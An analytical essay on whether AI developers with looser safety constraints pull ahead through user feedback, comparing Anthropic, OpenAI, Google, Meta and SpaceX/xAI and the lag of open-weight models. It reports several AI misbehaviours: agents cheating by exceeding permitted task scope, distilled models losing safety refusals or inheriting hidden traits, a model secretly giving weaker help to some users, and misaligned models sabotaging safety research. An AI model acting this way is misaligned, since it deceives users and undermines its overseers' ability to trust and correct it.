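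The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

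Open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's, rather than close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates for particular skills. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the Artificial Analysis index to find the first closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model.

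| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's overall index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's overall index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Artificial Analysis index (GLM-5.2 against GPT-5.4) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

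The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and leading developers do not release all their best models. It may also be shorter. *How far behind are open models?* explains that the first model to pass a threshold may have passed by luck. If closed models take more of the tests, they get more chances to pass by luck, which makes the lag look longer than it is.

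The best open-weight models are also useful for real work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's growth.

### What the lag reveals about feedback

Leading closed developers have more computing power than their open-weight rivals, as well as unpublished methods and private feedback. Together, these advantages keep them roughly four to seven months ahead after rivals have copied what they can. Private feedback therefore adds no more than that to their lead, unless something else, such as long safety tests, is holding them back.

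User feedback could account for much less of the lead. Suppose one leader would be five months ahead because of its computing power and another three because of feedback, but copying lets its rivals recover four. Its lead is then four months. A leader that had learned nothing from users would have the same lead if its computing power were worth eight months and its rivals also recovered four. Open-weight developers have users too, so the comparison is between developers with different amounts of feedback, not between those with feedback and those without it.

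A short lead can still be valuable, because a developer that always stays four months ahead can always sell the best model. But if it tests a finished model for six months, as in the example at the start, rivals may have published an equally good one by the time it launches. The developer could lose its lead this way even if feedback from deployment were worthless.

### Composer and Kimi

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, combines a rival's published model with the company's own training. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and Cursor used them as the base for Composer 2 and 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor first trained the model further on a large collection of code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions with the tools Composer has in the real product. Cursor used 25 times as many artificial tasks to train Composer 2.5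 as it did for Composer 2.

Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding agents, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, each running in its own developer's software. It cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Claude at its highest setting.

In Cursor's test of Composer 1.5, training on users' reactions brought only small gains, and the published recipe for Composer 2.5 focuses on code and artificial tasks. So most of Composer's success may have come from Kimi and from training that didn't need users.

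Any competitor can download Kimi but lacks the feedback Cursor collects from its users. Cursor gained access to that feedback by selling a popular code editor, not by having fewer safeguards. The editor at first offered other companies' models. A cautious company could use the same approach.

If the accusations against Moonshot are correct, Kimi had learned from Claude. Some of Claude's skills may then have reached Cursor, which competes with Anthropic's coding product, through Kimi, without Cursor copying Claude. Cursor is now training new models from scratch and may soon stop using Kimi.

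### Who gains from copying

Copying reduces the reward for deploying first. A cautious developer can download open weights, read published methods and enter the market with a model only a few months behind the best. It may also lose less to copying. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could withhold their best models or offer them only to selected customers, which would make distillation harder. A developer that vets its customers gets less feedback, but rivals can copy less of what it has learned.

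However, copying also favours companies that ignore rules. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors, although distillation is not illegal in itself. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, relays a report that ByteDance's founder forbade its researchers to distil rivals' models and accepted that this would slow the company's progress. Several smaller Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation have since overtaken ByteDance. A shortage of users can hardly explain why ByteDance fell behind, because it owns TikTok and a very popular chatbot.

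This is only one company, and other differences could explain its position. Its rule was also about respecting competitors' terms rather than preventing harm, so a developer could break such terms and still test its models carefully. The companies that ignored competitors' terms may still be penalized. In July, the US Treasury secretary warned of financial sanctions and a trade blacklist.

Safeguards may not survive copying. Anthropic says that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep them. It has a commercial interest in that argument, but several experiments support it:

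- In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a student copied a medical model's fluency but gave unsafe answers more often than either its teacher or the model it started from.
- *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can weaken refusals the student had already learned.
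- *DART* (2026) reports a student that learned to reason about a task but did not learn the teacher's restraint.

The losses vary. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that distillation protected private information better than other ways of teaching a model to reason, but made stereotypes more common. A student model can also acquire traits that nobody meant to copy. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a teacher's preferences for particular animals passed to students through its solutions to math problems.

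A developer can repair much of this damage with its own safety training, but that takes time and money. A company that copies to catch up quickly may skip that training unless its customers or regulators insist on it. Its model would then have many of the teacher's skills without the teacher's safeguards.

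## Do the AI developers with the fewest constraints lead?

If the flywheel strongly rewarded permissiveness, the AI developers with the fewest safety constraints should be leading by now. The table compares five American developers. SpaceX has owned xAI, which makes the Grok models, since February 2026.

The capability ranks come from the Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis combines the results of several tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the developers on 4 September, and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists the top three models on 18 November. The safety grades come from the *AI Safety Index*, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, published in December 2025. The cheating rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in which the security company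 Gray Swan published its tests of AI agents in 25 scenarios in December 2026. The user numbers come from the companies themselves and measure different things.

| Developer | Capability rank, September | Capability rank, November | Safety grade | Cheating rate | Reported users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | C+ | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) | No comparable figure |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | C+ | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 900 million a week (February 2026) |
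| Google | 7 | 3 | C | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 750 million a month (late 2025) |
| Meta | 3 | 4 or lower | D | – | 1 billion a month (May 2025) |
| SpaceX | 4 | 4 or lower | D | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 600 million a month, including users of X (January 2026) |

In November, the three developers with the best safety grades, out of eight graded by the institute, also had the three best models. If grades were unrelated to capability, this would happen by chance once in 56 times. But in September, Meta had the third-best model and Google the seventh-best, so only two of the top three matched. A match of at least two would happen by chance 29% of the time. With so few companies, one release can make the pattern appear or disappear, and comparing them cannot establish what caused it.

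The grades were also a year old by December 2026. They cover areas such as risk assessment, governance and disclosure, so they do not measure how much feedback a company gives up by being careful.

Cheating rates measure how models behave, not which constraints their developers accept. Google made both Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated in 62.8% of runs, and Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in 8.0%. A developer could also train a well-behaved model and sell it to anyone for any purpose. The rates also depend on how a test defines and detects cheating. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules forbid. The institute uses another model to look for such cases and treats its results as lower bounds because that model may miss some.

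### Why the largest audience hasn't brought a clear lead

OpenAI probably has the largest consumer audience, since its figure of 900 million counts only people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Its models have stayed near the top of the rankings without opening a clear lead. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 three points behind. Google took first place on 28 October with a model that only selected users could try (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Anthropic was back in first place three weeks later.

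Flat learning curves would explain this. If the curve's exponent were about 0.03, as found for Bing and for Chai's chatbots, a developer with ten times as much feedback as its rival would have a product about 7% better. If each developer also benefited from half of the other's feedback, the lead would be less than 2%, which the rival could overcome with one good release.

Google's recovery shows how quickly ranks can change for other reasons. On 30 September, 26 days after Google had ranked seventh, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the company's new model had scored 53, matching OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That was 23 points above Google's previous large model. Google's audience probably changed little in those weeks, but the company had gone more than seven months without releasing a large model. Argon, too, was available only to selected users at first. According to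 Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google credited the score to more computing power and organisational investment.

Meta already had a huge audience in April 2025, when its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers. It then spent heavily on data centres and recruited researchers from its rivals, and by September 2026 it ranked third. Meta had a huge audience both times, so the audience alone cannot explain the improvement.

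Still, the index may not capture some of what OpenAI learns from ChatGPT. It measures skills such as reasoning, programming and office work, so a model that got much better at understanding vague questions from ordinary people might score only slightly higher. OpenAI's audience also brings in subscription revenue, without which the company might not be near the top.

### Grok's safeguards

Of the five companies, SpaceX's AI unit comes closest to the permissive developer in the opening example. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI released Grok 4 the same month but did not publish a safety report for it until August.

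A bigger dispute began in late December 2025, when X users found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that around 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

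Most of the harm fell on the people in the pictures. SpaceX bought xAI within weeks, while the investigations were still open, and later sold shares to the public. The dispute therefore didn't stop xAI the way one accident stopped Cruise.

It is hard to see how the missing safeguard could have made Grok more capable, though. This kind of permissiveness attracts use but little useful feedback. Millions of requests to undress people may show a developer which pictures its users want, but they don't help a model learn to fix software or analyse a contract, which are the skills that Artificial Analysis tests and businesses pay for.

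SpaceX's AI unit also has constraints. It released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 with added safeguards to match the model's skill at cyberattack and defence, and did not offer the model in the European Union at first.

### What Cursor's data did for Grok

Grok 4.5 is the clearest public case of a developer using large amounts of deployment data to build a frontier model. In April, SpaceX obtained the right to buy Cursor, the code editor, for $60 billion. The two companies trained the model together before Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that the purchase was complete.

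Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which recorded how programmers work with their code, their tools and AI agents. This data is far richer than a record of clicks because it can show what an agent tried, what went wrong and how the programmer fixed it. Cursor had used live training for Tab and Composer, repeatedly adjusting models already in service, but this data went into building a new model.

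The result, Grok 4.5, was a good, cheap model, but it did not lead. Axios' *Scoop* reports that SpaceX's AI unit said the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on several tests, but did not claim that it beat the largest and latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In Artificial Analysis' July tests, Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task, about a ninth as much as Claude Fable 5.

Later versions of Grok did not close the gap. By late October, Grok 4.7 scored 1638 on a test of office work, compared with 1609 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1659 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 1678 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are Elo ratings, so Grok's 29-point lead over Carbon means that it would win about 54% of direct comparisons. Carbon was well ahead on the overall index. In November, Musk said that Grok 4.8, then unreleased, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits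 Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. In July, he had predicted that SpaceX would soon pass its rivals' best models.

Grok might have been further behind without Cursor's data. The companies did not publish results for a version trained without them. They also added scientific problems, research papers and reinforcement learning on difficult artificial tasks, so the published results do not isolate the effect of Cursor's data. That effect should be easiest to see on Cursor's own benchmark, but Cursor left out Grok's score because an old copy of Cursor's code had been accidentally included in the training data, giving Grok an unfair advantage.

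Cursor expected the deal to give it more computing power, including access to what it called the largest fleet of AI chips in the world. So Cursor had plenty of feedback from programmers but too few chips, while SpaceX had many chips but less of that feedback. This fits Demirer and colleagues' finding that data and computing are complements.

Careless handling of data could cut off some of that feedback. According to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*, engineers at Cursor found a potential problem in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent Cursor was developing for SpaceX. The investigation does not establish that SpaceX trained on anything confidential. But companies let Cursor see some of their most valuable code, and if they come to doubt its promises, they can forbid training or switch to another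 editor, which would deprive SpaceX of some of the feedback it paid for.

### Anthropic's mixture of rules

Anthropic is stricter than SpaceX about who may use its most dangerous models, but it is not especially strict about consumers' data. Until 2025, it generally did not train on consumers' chats. That August, it announced that it would start, and gave users until October to choose whether to allow it. The setting that allowed training was on by default. For people who allow training, Anthropic also extended how long it keeps chats from 30 days to five years. The change covered programming sessions in Claude Code on consumer plans, but not business customers.

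Anthropic presumably thought the data had value, since it risked its reputation for privacy to get it. The timing also fits the flywheel argument, because Anthropic loosened this constraint in autumn 2025 and had the highest-ranked model by the following summer. But its revenue, staff and computing power grew quickly in the same months, and its main rival, OpenAI, had been training on consumers' chats for years.

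Anthropic, by contrast, limited access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company initially judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release because they were so good at finding security weaknesses. In spring 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

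By early June, the small group of partners had found more than 10,000 critical vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*. A few hundred security teams can probably teach a developer more about the model's most dangerous skills, and where its safeguards fail, than millions of casual users could. Each vulnerability also gives a clear result, because an engineer can check whether it is real. However, finding flaws in software is not the same as producing training data, and Anthropic has not published how much it learned from this work.

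Anthropic said at the time that competitors might release similar models without such precautions within 6 to 12 months. It therefore believed it had enough of a lead to wait for a while.

### The price of keeping records

Anthropic began keeping conversations with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to catch misuse on 9 June, according to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*. This rule overrode agreements in which Anthropic had promised some customers to store nothing, and Forrester notes that those customers could not opt out.

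This safety constraint gave Anthropic more data but lost it business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) points to the discussion of data retention on page 49 and lists the rule among the reasons Anthropic had a difficult third quarter. Some users also disliked recent versions of Opus, and OpenAI had released the impressive GPT-6 Astra, so nobody can tell how many sales Anthropic lost because of the rule. Anthropic's revenue still grew by about 45% in three months.

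Anthropic soon softened its data retention rule. OpenAI had started to offer zero data retention for its frontier models, and *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic would eventually do the same. In November, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that business customers could now keep the records on their own servers.

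Competition had weakened a safety constraint, as the race models predict. OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for well-paying business customers who wanted developers to keep less data, so the cause was not a desire by Anthropic for more data. Anthropic had ruled out training new models on these customers' conversations, so it gave up a tool for catching misuse rather than a way to make its models more capable.

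### Losing the government as a customer

Anthropic's most expensive constraint may be its refusal of some military work. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused because this could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump announced a ban on Anthropic's products across the federal government, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against it. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

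Federal agencies do work that few other customers do, so Anthropic lost unusual feedback as well as sales, and some of both went to rivals. Within a day of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. But government users, especially those who handle secrets, are the least likely to let a developer keep their conversations for training, so losing them probably hurt Anthropic's revenue and reputation more than its flywheel.

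The refusal also brought in new users. That weekend, Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Since Anthropic trains on consumers' chats by default, a constraint on military use may have increased the feedback it received from consumers. It is unknown how many of the new users stayed, and download rankings measure short-term interest rather than lasting use.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

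In October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus for selling shares to the public, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which presents safety as part of what investors are buying. On the cover, the company describes itself as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects most of the board.

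The prospectus also treats safety as something that can hurt Anthropic's business. Anthropic warns that its dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. About 94 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks, including catastrophic ones. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident.

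These statements are only moderate evidence of what Anthropic believes. American companies list every serious risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look more like a normal company. He also concludes that it will not slow its development unilaterally. It accepts outside evaluators working inside the company, but it wants any further limits on the pace of development to apply to the whole industry.

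If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic accepts limits on particular uses and customers much more readily than a limit on its overall speed. It loses some sales when it turns a customer away, but if it alone slowed down, it could lose the lead that lets it turn customers away.

### Feedback without customers

Mowshowitz reads "closing the loop" as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the loop closes when AI agents can build and train the next models themselves, which is different from a data flywheel. On this reading, Anthropic's greatest need, if it is to win, is better AI for its own research, which doesn't depend on having more customers.

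Developers are already among the heaviest users of their own models. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software, and Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025 (Fortune (2026)). A chart described by Willison (2026) shows that daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that this spending had reached $2,400 a day at list prices by October. It also estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

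This use gives a developer much of what it would otherwise get from customers. Suppose an agent introduces an error while trying to speed up a training program. The program runs slowly or crashes, an engineer works out why, and the developer can turn the episode into a test or a training task. The engineer knows what the agent should have done, and no customer's privacy is at stake. The developer can also do this before it releases the model. Willison guesses that OpenAI's spending jumped in late July because researchers gained access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

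Grok 4.5 is a direct example of one model helping to train the next. Its developers used groups of agents running on the previous model to build and test practice environments. They estimated that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to complete.

There is much better evidence that AI speeds up its developers' work than that it gives them better feedback. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because an AI model can easily write more of them than a task needs. Decrypt reported that in October Google saw no significant acceleration in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. But by late November, The News International reported, the head of Google DeepMind was calling the use of AI to help build later AI a major factor in the company's recent gains. Staff at an AI company also work mainly on software and experiments, so they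 can't show a model where it fails at nursing or tax law. A developer that wants to sell to those professions still needs people from them.

A limit on public release has little effect on this kind of learning. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview from the public and still use it in its own research from the start. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, objected in June that this made matters worse. He argued that a leading developer that really wants to slow down self-improving AI should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Anthropic had just done nearly the opposite by building Fable 5 to give deliberately weaker help to people developing frontier models, without telling them. It expected this policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and dropped it after researchers protested.

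If internal use becomes the main source of improvement, the constraints that slow a developer will be those on what AI agents may do inside the company. Checking every change an agent makes takes time, so a developer that checks less may move faster, but it also takes on a new risk. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that misaligned models could undermine its safety research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models. Such damage could stay hidden for a long time and would harm the developer as well as outsiders.

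### Computing power, money and talent

Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at that rate. That quarter, $5 billion of short-term computing turned an operating profit into a loss. This spending suggests that a shortage of chips constrained Anthropic more than a shortage of user feedback did.

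Efficiency matters as well as the number of chips. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, explained this in a video for investors that Willison transcribed. If a model needs 100 units of computing power, a method that is four times as efficient reduces that to 25. Such improvements multiply, so a second method that doubles efficiency would reduce it to 12.5. Brown said that Mythos had got Claude running on a new type of chip in three days, a job that once took dozens of engineers months. He was seeking investment from his audience, but the arithmetic is sound, and none of these gains requires a less cautious release.

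Computing power alone does not explain the order either. Axios reports that SpaceX has so much that it leases some to Anthropic and Google, but SpaceX still trails both. It may lack the people to use its computing power well. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026. Meta's rise after its hiring campaign also suggests that researchers matter, although Meta bought many chips at the same time.

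### Whether leaders can simply afford caution

In this comparison, a developer's position may affect its constraints, rather than the other way round. A developer with the best model and plenty of money can turn away customers and hold back a release. One that is behind may feel it has to take risks, as some laggards do in the race models.

If dropping safeguards added 5 points to a developer's score, but only developers 15 points behind were willing to do it, the permissive developers would still end up 10 points behind. Anyone comparing the companies afterwards might conclude that permissiveness had held them back, when it had helped every one of them. Grok's position is compatible with this explanation, since xAI started in 2023, years after OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and may have used looser rules to attract people who already had a good chatbot.

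Anthropic's record fits the same story less well. It refused the Pentagon's terms when it had a great deal to lose, and it held back Mythos Preview while preparing to sell shares. But according to Mowshowitz, it had $131 billion in hand by October, and a poorer company might have given in.

Changes within one company are better evidence than differences between companies, because a company's founders, culture and history stay roughly the same. SpaceX acquired an enormous supply of feedback in 2026 and stayed behind the leaders. Google climbed from seventh place to first in less than two months with models it had not yet released to the public. Both companies changed other things too, but neither result is what we would expect from a strong flywheel.
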